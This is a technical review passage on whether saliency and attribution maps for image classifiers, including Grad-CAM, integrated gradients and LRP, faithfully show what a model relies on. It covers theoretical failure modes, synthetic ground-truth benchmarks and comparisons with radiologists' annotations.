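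*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traces the long vectors to an earlier step, in which patches take in information from the class token. In a 24-layer DINOv2 model, the affected patches did this most strongly around layer 15, and their vectors began to grow a few layers later. When Ma's group blocked this flow of information, the average length of these vectors fell from 523 to 124. This is good evidence that the flow is a cause, though probably not the only one, since the affected vectors were still more than twice as long as ordinary ones.

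These findings matter most for methods that display the contents of patch vectors, such as Grad-CAM on a transformer or a sparse autoencoder applied to patches. They matter less for occlusion and pixel gradients, which measure the effect of the pixels wherever the network stores the information.

### Backpropagation rules that lose the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that under some rules, the map from layer-wise relevance propagation barely depends on the class being explained, even though the method starts from that class's logit. The proof covers the *z*<sup>+</sup>-rule, which passes relevance back only through positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector into nearly the same pattern.

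A network with two units per layer shows how this happens. Let each unit pass 0.7 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 0.3 to the other. "Pneumonia" starts with relevance (1, 0) and "healthy" with (0, 1):

| Layers passed | "Pneumonia" | "Healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | (0.468, 0.532) |
| 10 | (0.50005, 0.49995) | (0.49995, 0.50005) |

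Each step averages the relevance of the two units, and no later step can restore the difference between them. The difference can survive if some contributions are negative. For example, if each unit passes 1.5 times its relevance to the unit directly below and −0.5 times its relevance to the other, total relevance is still conserved, but the relevance for "pneumonia" becomes (1.5, −0.5) after one layer and (2.5, −1.5) after two.

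On a standard CNN, Sixt's group found almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. They observed similar behaviour in deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backprop, PatternAttribution and guided backpropagation, although the last fails for a different mathematical reason. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME do not have this problem. Neither does LRP's basic rule, which keeps negative contributions.

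Many LRP users apply the basic rule near the output and a positive rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that, with this combination, changing the class could alter the brightness of broad areas in one CNN's maps, but not the details within them. The combination did not solve the problem in ResNet-50. A detailed map from these methods may therefore show edges and textures that the early layers detected, regardless of which class the user asked about. Photographs with a single object hide this error because they contain no second object for the map to highlight wrongly.

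### Regions that correct other regions

A region can affect the score even if it reveals nothing about the label. Let *z* be the clouding caused by disease and *η* the exposure of the film, which varies independently of the disease. A lung patch has brightness *x*<sub>1</sub> = *z* + *η*, and an empty strip beside the body has brightness *x*<sub>2</sub> = *η*. The classifier can recover the clouding exactly by subtraction:

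$$f(x)=x_1-x_2=z$$

Statisticians call *x*<sub>2</sub> a suppressor variable because it does not predict the disease but removes a disturbance from a variable that does. If *z* = 1 and *η* = 3, gradient × input assigns 4 to the lung and −3 to the empty strip. A map of absolute values would show the strip almost as brightly as the lung.

Whether this is an error depends on what the map should show. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls a feature important if it is statistically associated with the label, so the strip should receive zero importance. By that standard, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods perform poorly. But the classifier does use the strip, since changing it changes the classifier's score. The map is faithful to the model, and the mistake is to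 conclude that the strip contains a sign of disease.

A developer who mistakes the strip for a shortcut and crops it out makes the classifier worse, because it can no longer correct for exposure. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods which score suppressors cannot be used to answer questions about confounding, because they do not distinguish suppressors from features associated with the label. The developer also has to check the training data, where the metal letter would be more common on films with pneumonia, but the strip's brightness would be the same with and without the disease.

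### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what users can infer from a map, even a perfectly computed one, if the method is both complete and linear. The scores of a complete method add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of Shapley-value methods, have both properties.

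The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature varies within a fixed distance of its current value. The user applies a rule to the attribution scores to choose between two behaviours, such as "the output stays the same" and "the output rises". The model may be any member of a class rich enough to combine either behaviour near the current value with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. The baseline must also include values outside the range the user asks about.

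Under these conditions, every rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule reports the second behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it. Specificity is the corresponding probability for the first behaviour. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

Four models with a single pixel show why. The pixel has brightness 0.8, the baseline is black, and the score from integrated gradients is *f*(0.8) − *f*(0):

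| Model's output as brightness increases from 0 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 at brightness 0.5, then stays at 1 | 1 | none |
| Rises in a straight line from 0, reaches 1 at 0.8 and keeps rising | 1 | output rises |
| Stays at 1 throughout | 0 | none |
| Falls from 1 to 0 at 0.4, returns to 1 at 0.8 and keeps rising | 0 | output rises |

Each score is compatible with both behaviours. The score depends on the model's output at the baseline, but the question is only about what happens near 0.8, and a flexible model can combine any baseline output with any behaviour near 0.8. The general proof uses models that depend on only one of many features. Linearity reduces the problem to that feature, and completeness then fixes its score.

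The theorem covers only complete and linear attribution methods and one type of question. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. A plain gradient is outside the theorem's scope and gives the correct answer to the question if the change is small enough. The theorem also describes the worst case, so it does not imply that every map is misleading. For instance, all the methods in the paper recover the behaviour of a linear model.

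Training might also favour networks for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by varying single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range, using ten networks on each of three sets of small images. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing, but so did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. One pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier, so this experiment is weaker evidence about whole regions. The theorem, however, also applies to groups of features.

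*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, about strongly correlated features. If the metal letter and the clouding nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on the letter, and another may produce an equally accurate classifier that relies on the clouding. To be faithful to both classifiers, a ranking of the two features must change between runs. It can stay the same only if it is wrong about one classifier or leaves the features unranked.

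Users can avoid the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues by testing the model directly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, they can try *n* random values within a distance *δ* and see whether the output ever changes by more than *ε*. If the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive feature with a probability of at least

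$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five runs of the classifier are enough to detect a sensitive pixel with a probability of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary independently. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau's group estimates that a probability above 90 per cent requires roughly 20,000 runs.

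A narrower question takes much less computation to answer. A developer can check whether the classifier would still label one film "pneumonia" without the metal letter by covering the letter and running the classifier once.

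## Tests in which the relevant region is known in advance

Theory shows that a map can highlight the wrong place, but not how often the usual methods do so on real networks. To measure that, researchers need images for which they already know what the model relied on. They don't know this for an ordinary chest X-ray.

Classifiers use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself, so an outline drawn around the object can't establish whether an explanation marks the right region. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) mentions classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Hiding regions and running the model again is also inconclusive, because the result can depend on what replaces them. Researchers therefore build images, or even networks, in which only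 one region can be relevant to the model's output.

### Four photographs in one image

The simplest test arranges photographs of four different classes in a 2-by-2 grid. A researcher computes the map for the class of one tile, and all of the map's positive score should fall inside that tile. This test, called the grid pointing game, is the EPG with the tile as the annotated region, so a uniform map scores 25 per cent. Nobody has to draw boxes, and a map that always concentrates on the centre of the image has no advantage.

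In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) ran this test on two CNNs, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence when each was shown alone. Grad-CAM did well when applied to the last feature maps, but gradient methods applied to the pixels did badly. Their positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it.

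A low score doesn't prove that the map is wrong, because the network processes the whole grid and every tile can affect every class score. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the features of the second dog influenced the score for the first. A map that highlights both dogs is then faithful, but the test penalises it.

### Cutting the network

Rao's group removed this ambiguity by changing the network. In their stricter test, DiFull, each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately, so no receptive field crosses the border between tiles. Each tile also has its own copy of the final classification step, which receives only that tile's features. The score for the class in the top left tile therefore cannot depend on the other three tiles, and anything the map highlights in them must be an error. To make such errors more likely, the researchers put a second photograph of the same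 class in the bottom right tile.

Grad-CAM highlighted both copies, although only the top left one affects the score, because the method gives the whole feature map a single weight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also demonstrated this averaging error. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient, did not produce this error.

The error occurs only when cells have unequal gradients, so the result is evidence against Grad-CAM mainly for networks whose later layers treat positions differently and for maps computed at earlier layers. Rao and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to rely on a fixed region of the image.

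Gradients and integrated gradients passed DiFull almost perfectly because a pixel with no connection to the score necessarily has a gradient of zero, however noisy the map is elsewhere. Occlusion passed for a similar reason, since covering a disconnected tile does not change the score. RISE, whose random masks also give credit to uninvolved regions, located the right tile well in only about half of the images. These results do not measure accuracy within the tile, where the correct location remains unknown.

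### Why gradient maps did badly on ordinary grids

Part of the gap between Grad-CAM and the gradient methods came from the choice of layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last step of the network, whereas a method that traces the output back to the pixels has to explain all of it. When Rao and colleagues also applied integrated gradients and gradient × input to the last feature maps, both methods located the right tile about as well as Grad-CAM.

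The rest came largely from noise, which distorts a score based only on positive values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the right tile have values of 5 and −4, and two in a wrong tile have 4 and −5. The right tile then has 5/9 of the positive score, or 56 per cent. Averaging each pair first gives 0.5 and −0.5, which raises the right tile's share to 100 per cent.

Rao's group smoothed the maps with a sliding window. When the window was 257 pixels wide, integrated gradients computed at the pixels beat Grad-CAM on the CNN VGG11. But each tile is only 224 pixels wide, so a map smoothed this much can indicate the right photograph but very little within it. Smoothing did not help gradient × input on ResNet-18. That network uses batch normalisation, which recentres values around zero, and the researchers suspected that this scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they added batch normalisation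 to a VGG network, smoothing stopped helping there too.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the tests to seven CNNs and added LRP, which scored highest overall, though its success depended on the rule used. With the γ-rule, values of γ up to 0.01 located the tile poorly, particularly for attributions at the pixels. Larger values and the purely positive *z*<sup>+</sup>-rule did well. According to the paper, this is because they carry the signs found at the last layer back to the pixels and neglect the negative contributions in between.

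In experiments by Sixt and colleagues, a similar mixture of rules let the class affect only broad areas of one CNN's maps. A tile is a broad area, so LRP can score highly on the grid test even if the fine detail in its maps has little to do with the class.

### Transformers and B-cos networks

Wróbel and colleagues published grid results for transformers in February 2026, including results for their own method, DAVE. They built 500 grids of four photographs. The table gives the percentage of the positive score that fell in the right tile. A uniform map would get 25. ViT, DeiT and DeiT III are standard transformers trained with labels. DINO learned from unlabelled images, and the researchers then trained a linear classifier on top of it. The second B-cos network starts with convolutional layers. LeGrad uses gradients with respect to the attention matrices, and Chefer-LRP combines attention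 with relevance propagation.

| Method | ViT | DeiT | DeiT III | DINO | B-cos | B-cos with convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 33 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 56 | 55 |
| SmoothGrad | 34 | 30 | 31 | 33 | 60 | 61 |
| Integrated gradients | 40 | 36 | 32 | 37 | 58 | 58 |
| LeGrad | 48 | 43 | 35 | 29 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 58 | 55 | 54 | 37 | – | – |
| Chefer-LRP | 55 | 55 | 52 | 50 | – | – |
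| B-cos network's own map | – | – | – | – | 80 | 88 |
| DAVE | 60 | 64 | 66 | 51 | 84 | 88 |

Pixel gradients are barely better than a uniform map on standard transformers, as they were on CNNs. Even the best method places at least a third of its positive score in the wrong tiles. Some of that misplaced score may be faithful to the model, because the test leaves the network intact and self-attention lets every tile exchange information with every other.

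The maps of the B-cos networks score much higher, but the method doesn't account for the whole gain, because the score for gradient × input also rises, from about 30 per cent on standard transformers to about 55 per cent on B-cos networks. The evidence for a class may be easier to separate by location in these networks, whichever method produces the map.

Wróbel's group also scored the maps against boxes around the object in ordinary photographs. On DINO, 82 per cent of LeGrad's positive score fell inside the boxes, compared with 29 per cent in the right tile of a grid. With this model, LeGrad evidently found objects but hardly distinguished the object of the chosen class from the other three in the grid, a weakness that a test on photographs with a single main object can't reveal.

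### Questions about rendered scenes

Grids have unnatural borders, and their tiles still contain backgrounds. Arras and colleagues instead used computer-generated scenes in which everything apart from the objects is a plain grey surface. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders that vary in size, colour and material. A network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers.

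The correct region depends on the question, so it can differ between questions about the same image. Finding it is harder than finding the only object in a photograph, and the target is often small or partly hidden. The software that draws the scene also records which pixels belong to each object, so nobody has to trace outlines by hand. Of the roughly 140,000 questions, 39,761 concern a single object.

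One of the two scores is the EPG, the share of the map's total that falls on the target. If the target contains N pixels, the other score is the fraction of the map's N highest-scoring pixels that lie on it. For example, if the sphere covers 400 pixels and 300 of the map's top 400 pixels lie on it, the score is 0.75. Neither score requires the map to follow the object's outline exactly.

The relevant region is less certain for questions that involve several objects. To count the objects to the left of a grey cube, the network needs the cube, the objects on its left and perhaps the other objects too, so that it can exclude them. Arras and colleagues defined three versions of the target region for such questions, ranging from the objects that the question singles out to every object considered at any step. Even the simple questions leave some doubt, because a network may have to examine the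 other objects to rule them out as the tiny cyan sphere, and a faithful map could then highlight them.

In the comparison of ten explanation methods, the researchers tried ten ways of merging the three colour channels into one map, as well as different settings for several methods, and reported the best result for each method. A developer who doesn't know the correct region can't choose settings this way, so the published scores are closer to the best a method can do than to what a user should expect from its default settings.

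### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. A researcher can remove one part, redraw the bird and see how the model's output changes. Redrawing avoids the grey patch that occlusion would leave.

According to Domeniconi and colleagues, the overall score is the average of three results. Completeness measures how well the explanation captures the parts that the model needs. Correctness is the correlation between the importance the explanation assigns to each part and the change in the output. Contrastivity measures whether the explanation moves to the right parts when the class changes.

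FunnyBirds scores explanations by part rather than by pixel, so it can also compare heatmaps with the explanations built into models such as prototype networks. The scores lose spatial detail, because a loose blob over the wing and an exact outline of it can receive the same score. Like occlusion, removing single parts can understate their importance when either of two parts is enough to identify the bird.

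### Small shapes on crowded backgrounds

In 2026, Domeniconi's group designed a set of images to test finer detail. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded page from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shape's colour, angle, size and position are random. Some shapes are very small, which puts methods that produce coarse blobs at a disadvantage.

All six classes share the same backgrounds, so a model can't use the background to tell them apart, and the test images use pages that were not in the training set. The four networks in the study reached about 99 per cent accuracy under these conditions, which is good evidence that they relied on the shape but doesn't show which part of it they used.

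The researchers score a map by its cosine similarity with a mask of the entire shape, but a network might identify a triangle from one corner. If a map uniformly marks exactly the quarter of the shape that the network used, its similarity is √(1/4) = 0.5. A map that uniformly covers the whole shape plus three times as much background also scores 0.5, although it is much less precise. Empty shapes raise another problem. The pixels inside an empty circle belong to the background, but they are relevant because they show that the circle isn't filled.

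Domeniconi and colleagues used the shapes mainly to compare measures for judging maps. They computed ten kinds of map and checked which measures agreed with the similarity score. The widely used Average Drop agreed least. It multiplies the image by the map and records how far the class probability falls. A map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere only darkens the image, yet on real photographs it scored about as well as genuine maps. A good Average Drop is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right place. The group's own measure, which combines three others, agreed best.

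### Photographs with a local edit

Tests on artificial scenes don't show how the methods behave on real photographs. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov et al., 2026) studies detectors that estimate whether a photograph in a shop review is AI-generated. The data also include 368 real photographs in which an AI tool inserted an object or repainted an area. In principle, these photographs contain signs of AI only in the area the tool was asked to change.

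The detectors were trained on fully generated images, and the first one classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real. One test blurs each photograph, starting with the regions that a map scores highest, and measures how far the detector's score falls. On the edited photographs, no map did better in this test than a random map. The researchers attribute this to the detector. If it doesn't respond to the edit, the edited region contains no evidence it uses, so that region is the wrong answer to test the maps against.

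Earlier work on this detector shows how that can happen. The researchers had collected the genuine photographs and the generated images in different file formats, and a model trained on them scored almost perfectly by recognising the format. They then converted the generated images to the format of the real ones, but the retrained model, which became the first detector, learned to recognise the conversion instead. Compression leaves traces all over an image, so no highlighted region would have exposed this.

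A second detector, trained after both kinds of image had gone through the same conversion, recognised 142 of the 368 edits, while the first recognised 19. With the second detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on 200 edited photographs, and 8 beat it on 60 fully generated images. The table shows results for some of the maps, in bold where the 95 per cent interval lies entirely above zero. The last column gives results for the ordinary pointing game, with the edited area as the target.

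| Map | Advantage over random, edited | Advantage over random, fully generated | Peak inside the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | **0.177** | **0.106** | – |
| Occlusion | **0.176** | **0.113** | 61% |
| Attention rollout | **0.159** | **0.078** | 42% |
| Region ensemble (the study's own) | **0.155** | **0.059** | 44% |
| SmoothGrad | **0.128** | **0.069** | 30% |
| Integrated gradients | **0.119** | **0.069** | 17% |
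| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 10% |
| Blob in the centre of the image | 0.037 | −0.058 | 56% |
| Edges in the image | 0.015 | −0.037 | 65% |

Neither of the two controls at the bottom uses the detector. The edge map still had the best pointing score of any map that the study could score on all 200 photographs, because edits tend to be central objects with clear outlines. Judging the maps by location alone would therefore rank an edge filter above nearly every real explanation. In contrast, the peak of the integrated gradients map was rarely inside the edit, even though blurring the pixels it ranked highest lowered the detector's score.

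No variant of Grad-CAM beat the random map on either set of images. Kuturin and colleagues limit their negative findings to this task. Signs of AI generation are faint statistical patterns spread across a texture rather than compact objects, and other researchers have found that several methods do beat a random map in object recognition. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) similarly calls explanation maps an "ill-suited format" for deepfake detectors and proposes counterfactual images instead.

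The study has weaknesses. One editing tool often changed pixels outside the area it was told to edit. In its median picture, 34.5 per cent of the changed area lay outside, compared with about 1 per cent or less for the other two tools. Blurring the regions also favours occlusion, which itself works by blurring. In a check on the first detector, the researchers filled the regions with an average colour instead, and their own region-based maps went from worse than random to better than random, although the uncertainty was too large to establish either result.

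Restoring the original photograph's pixels would be a cleaner intervention, since the result would look like a real picture and contain no signs of AI in that area. Kuturin's group recommend this in their appendix, but for the scores they report, they blurred the area or, in the one check, replaced it with the average colour.

### Scrambling the weights

Another kind of test, which needs no known region, replaces a network's learned weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

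Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They scrambled networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation barely changed until the scrambling reached the early layers. Such maps can look sharp and convincing because they trace edges in the image, whatever the later layers have learned. In a second version, the researchers trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

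Arras and colleagues accept the check as an auxiliary test but object that it doesn't measure how well a method explains a real prediction. The check compares the model of interest with a different, useless model. A method that drew fresh random numbers each time would pass, since its maps would differ every time.

A method can also fail because of the image itself. Gradient × input gives zero to every black pixel, whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, the maps of the trained and scrambled networks therefore both show the digit's shape, and a similarity measure may rate them as nearly the same. This doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights.

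Researchers still use the check, sometimes in a reduced form. Kuturin and colleagues keep the large image encoder fixed and retrain only the small classifier on top of it, using shuffled labels. Their check covers ten images and doesn't work for gradient methods, and they have not implemented the layer-by-layer version. They warn that a missing result does not count as a pass.

Attention rollout must fail this version because it never uses the classifier on top, so its map would be identical for any detector built on the same encoder. Yet it came third in the blurring test, well ahead of the random map, probably because the encoder gives more attention to parts of a photograph that matter for many tasks, including this one. A map can therefore do better than chance at finding influential regions without containing any information about what the detector learned.

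### From a test scene to a working classifier

Failing one of these tests is a good reason to distrust a method, particularly when the error is certain, as in DiFull. The developer should still check whether the cause of the failure, such as the unequal gradients behind Grad-CAM's error, exists in the network being explained.

A developer learns less from a pass than from a failure. Rao's group call a good result on DiFull necessary but not sufficient, and Domeniconi's group acknowledge that their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes. Results also change with the model even when the images stay the same, so a score from someone else's network is a poor substitute for a test on one's own. Smoothing helped gradient × input on one CNN but not on another, and most of Kuturin's maps went from no better than random to clearly better after a change of detector.

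For the pneumonia classifier, such a test is fairly easy to run. The developer can paste the metal letter into films of healthy patients and keep those in which the pneumonia score rises. Only the letter has changed, so it must have caused the rise, and a useful map for "pneumonia" should highlight it. If the score doesn't rise in any film, the classifier probably doesn't use the letter, and the test can't show whether the map would have highlighted it if it did. A successful test also doesn't cover shortcuts that have no location to highlight, such as the overall brightness of the film.

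## Comparisons with regions marked by people

Few images have a known answer, such as the position of a pasted letter, so researchers often compare explanation maps with boxes or outlines that people have drawn on ordinary photographs and scans. The scores depend heavily on how closely the box or outline follows the object.

### Boxes and outlines on the same photographs

In a benchmark published in August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 attribution methods to 8 networks, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. Each photograph has an exact outline of its main object. They scored the pointing game against the smallest rectangle around the outline. For the gradient methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, they also computed the EPG against the outline itself. The table gives the pointing score and then the EPG for some combinations of method and network. Chance is about 0.61 for the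 pointing score and 0.18 for the EPG.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
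| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.66 / 0.38 |

Eight of the eleven methods that run on ResNet-50 score at least 0.92 against boxes. But the boxes cover 59 per cent of the image on average and the objects only 18 per cent, so more than two thirds of the area inside the boxes is background. A map with one compact bright patch near the middle will score a hit on nearly every photograph. Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B means only that the peak of its map always fell inside a large box.

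The same Swin-B maps score 0.51 against the outlines, and no method exceeds 0.60 on any network. Nishankar's group conclude that scoring against boxes badly overstates success. But part of the drop comes from scoring the whole map rather than just its peak. A square object that fills 18 per cent of a 224-pixel image is 96 pixels wide. An even blob that covered the object and extended 16 pixels (half a grid cell) past each edge would have an EPG of (96/128)² = 0.56. Grad-CAM's 0.58 on ResNet-50 is therefore about what one would expect from a map that is correctly placed but too coarse to follow the object's shape.

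When maps are compared with the object's outline, VarGrad's finer maps match or beat Grad-CAM's on five of the eight networks. Even the best maps put about 40 per cent of their score outside the object. The outlines alone can't show how much of this is error, because the networks may also use the background.

On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM scores below chance against boxes and close to chance against outlines. The researchers attribute this to the network's nearly uniform features, which varied only about half as much from cell to cell as Swin-B's on 20 images. VarGrad scores 0.92 against boxes and 0.57 against outlines on the same network, so the object evidently influences the output in a way that Grad-CAM fails to show.

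Nishankar and colleagues tested whether results carry over between networks by ranking the methods by pointing score on each network and correlating the rankings for every pair of networks. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order on both networks, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.21 to 0.48, and for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since the top eight methods on ResNet-50 have nearly equal scores. Noise is less likely to explain large changes, such as the fall in Grad-CAM++'s score from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16, which is worse than a random point. A good result on ResNet-50 is therefore a poor reason to choose a method for another network.

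The benchmark's results don't establish whether the maps that land on objects are also the faithful ones. One of its two faithfulness tests changes random sets of pixels and correlates the effect on the output with those pixels' scores in the map. The average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09 for every combination of method and network, with no statistically significant difference between methods. The other test separated the methods slightly better, but Grad-CAM's result changed sign between networks.

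### A dot in the middle of the frame

People tend to place the subject of a picture near the centre, so a map can score well by being bright there. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, measured how well such a map scores on 300 video clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and the objects. The map, one of their controls, always peaks at the centre of the frame, whatever the model or video.

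The table lists the pointing scores alongside results from a faithfulness test on clips from the same collection. In that test, the researchers restore each frame's patches in the order of their map scores, then remove them in the same order. They subtract the average class probability during removal from the average during restoration. MambaLRP is a version of relevance propagation for the type of network they used, and READ is their own method.

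| Map | Peak inside a box | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| Centre of the frame | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.45 |

A dot in the middle of the image scores 0.70 in the pointing game, which would look respectable in a paper that reported no controls. Integrated gradients score no better than the dot and Layer-CAM scores worse, yet both are clearly more faithful, so the pointing game does not capture something real about them. Agreement with the boxes is still informative, because the two maps that clearly beat the dot are also the two most faithful. The dot is more faithful than a random map, presumably because the model does use what is in the middle of the frame.

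### Radiologists as the benchmark

The best-known medical comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), in which Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven methods on several networks and compared them with a new human benchmark. The tests covered ten conditions, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs, according to Harvard Medical School's news article *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the human benchmark on small findings and those with complex shapes. It located findings better when the model was more confident.

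Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a new CNN and a new vision transformer and tested them on 520 findings that radiologists had also located for a benchmark. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5 per cent of findings with the CNN and 38.1 per cent with the vision transformer. The points radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the outline 88.8 per cent of the time, so the gap between the maps and radiologists was still wide four years after the original benchmark.

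The averages combine very different results for different findings. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, the CNN's maps located an enlarged heart in 96.4 per cent of cases. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, they located thickening of the lung's lining in only 5.3 per cent. Qiu found that a box in a fixed position can locate an enlarged heart every time, which makes the maps' success with hearts less impressive.

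Three-dimensional scans are harder because the map must also identify the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) compared a three-dimensional CNN, explained by Grad-CAM, with their own model, which encodes each slice with a pretrained vision transformer and then combines the slices with a second, smaller transformer. Its maps combine the second transformer's attention to each slice with the attention inside the slice. A radiologist with five years' experience, who was not told which model had produced each map, judged 50 maps of each kind for each type of scan.

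| Scan | Grad-CAM: right slice | Grad-CAM: core of lesion | Attention: right slice | Attention: core of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The attention maps are far more useful to a radiologist who wants help finding the right slice. Within that slice, they still missed the core of the lesion more often than they found it, and in knee images they nearly always missed it.

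The study doesn't show that attention is a better explanation method than Grad-CAM, because the model and the method changed together. The new model was more accurate, especially on torn knee cartilage, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.85 against 0.69 for the CNN. (This measure is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier that often misclassifies knees may not be detecting the tear, in which case a faithful map should not highlight the tear either. Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that their two criteria are subjective and that using several radiologists would have made the result more robust.

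Some studies report much better agreement. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images of lungs. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) reports an IoU of 0.16 for Grad-CAM and 0.26 for Grad-CAM++ on brain tumours. Since both studies used Grad-CAM, the difference between 0.72 and 0.16 must come from the networks, the images or the scoring, and neither figure is much help in predicting how Grad-CAM will perform on another hospital's scans.

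Lenient criteria can also produce high agreement. In the developers' evaluation of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps, all from correctly classified X-rays. They found "complete or partial" correspondence with the expected region in 95 heatmaps and attention to artefacts in 9, so at least 4 heatmaps were counted as matching even though they also highlighted an artefact.

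### When the model looks elsewhere

Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, list three possible reasons for a mismatch between a human's map and a model's. The model may use unsuitable parts of the image, the attribution method may misreport what the model uses, or the people may be wrong about which parts matter. The overlap score can't be used to tell these cases apart.

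Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, ran four published AI systems on mammograms from 191 women with cancer and 191 without. They compared Grad-CAM maps with lesion outlines that two radiologists had agreed on, using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The system that detected cancer best had the lowest median overlap, 4.2 per cent. The highest median was 38 per cent, even though the researchers had set each map's threshold to maximise its overlap with the lesion.

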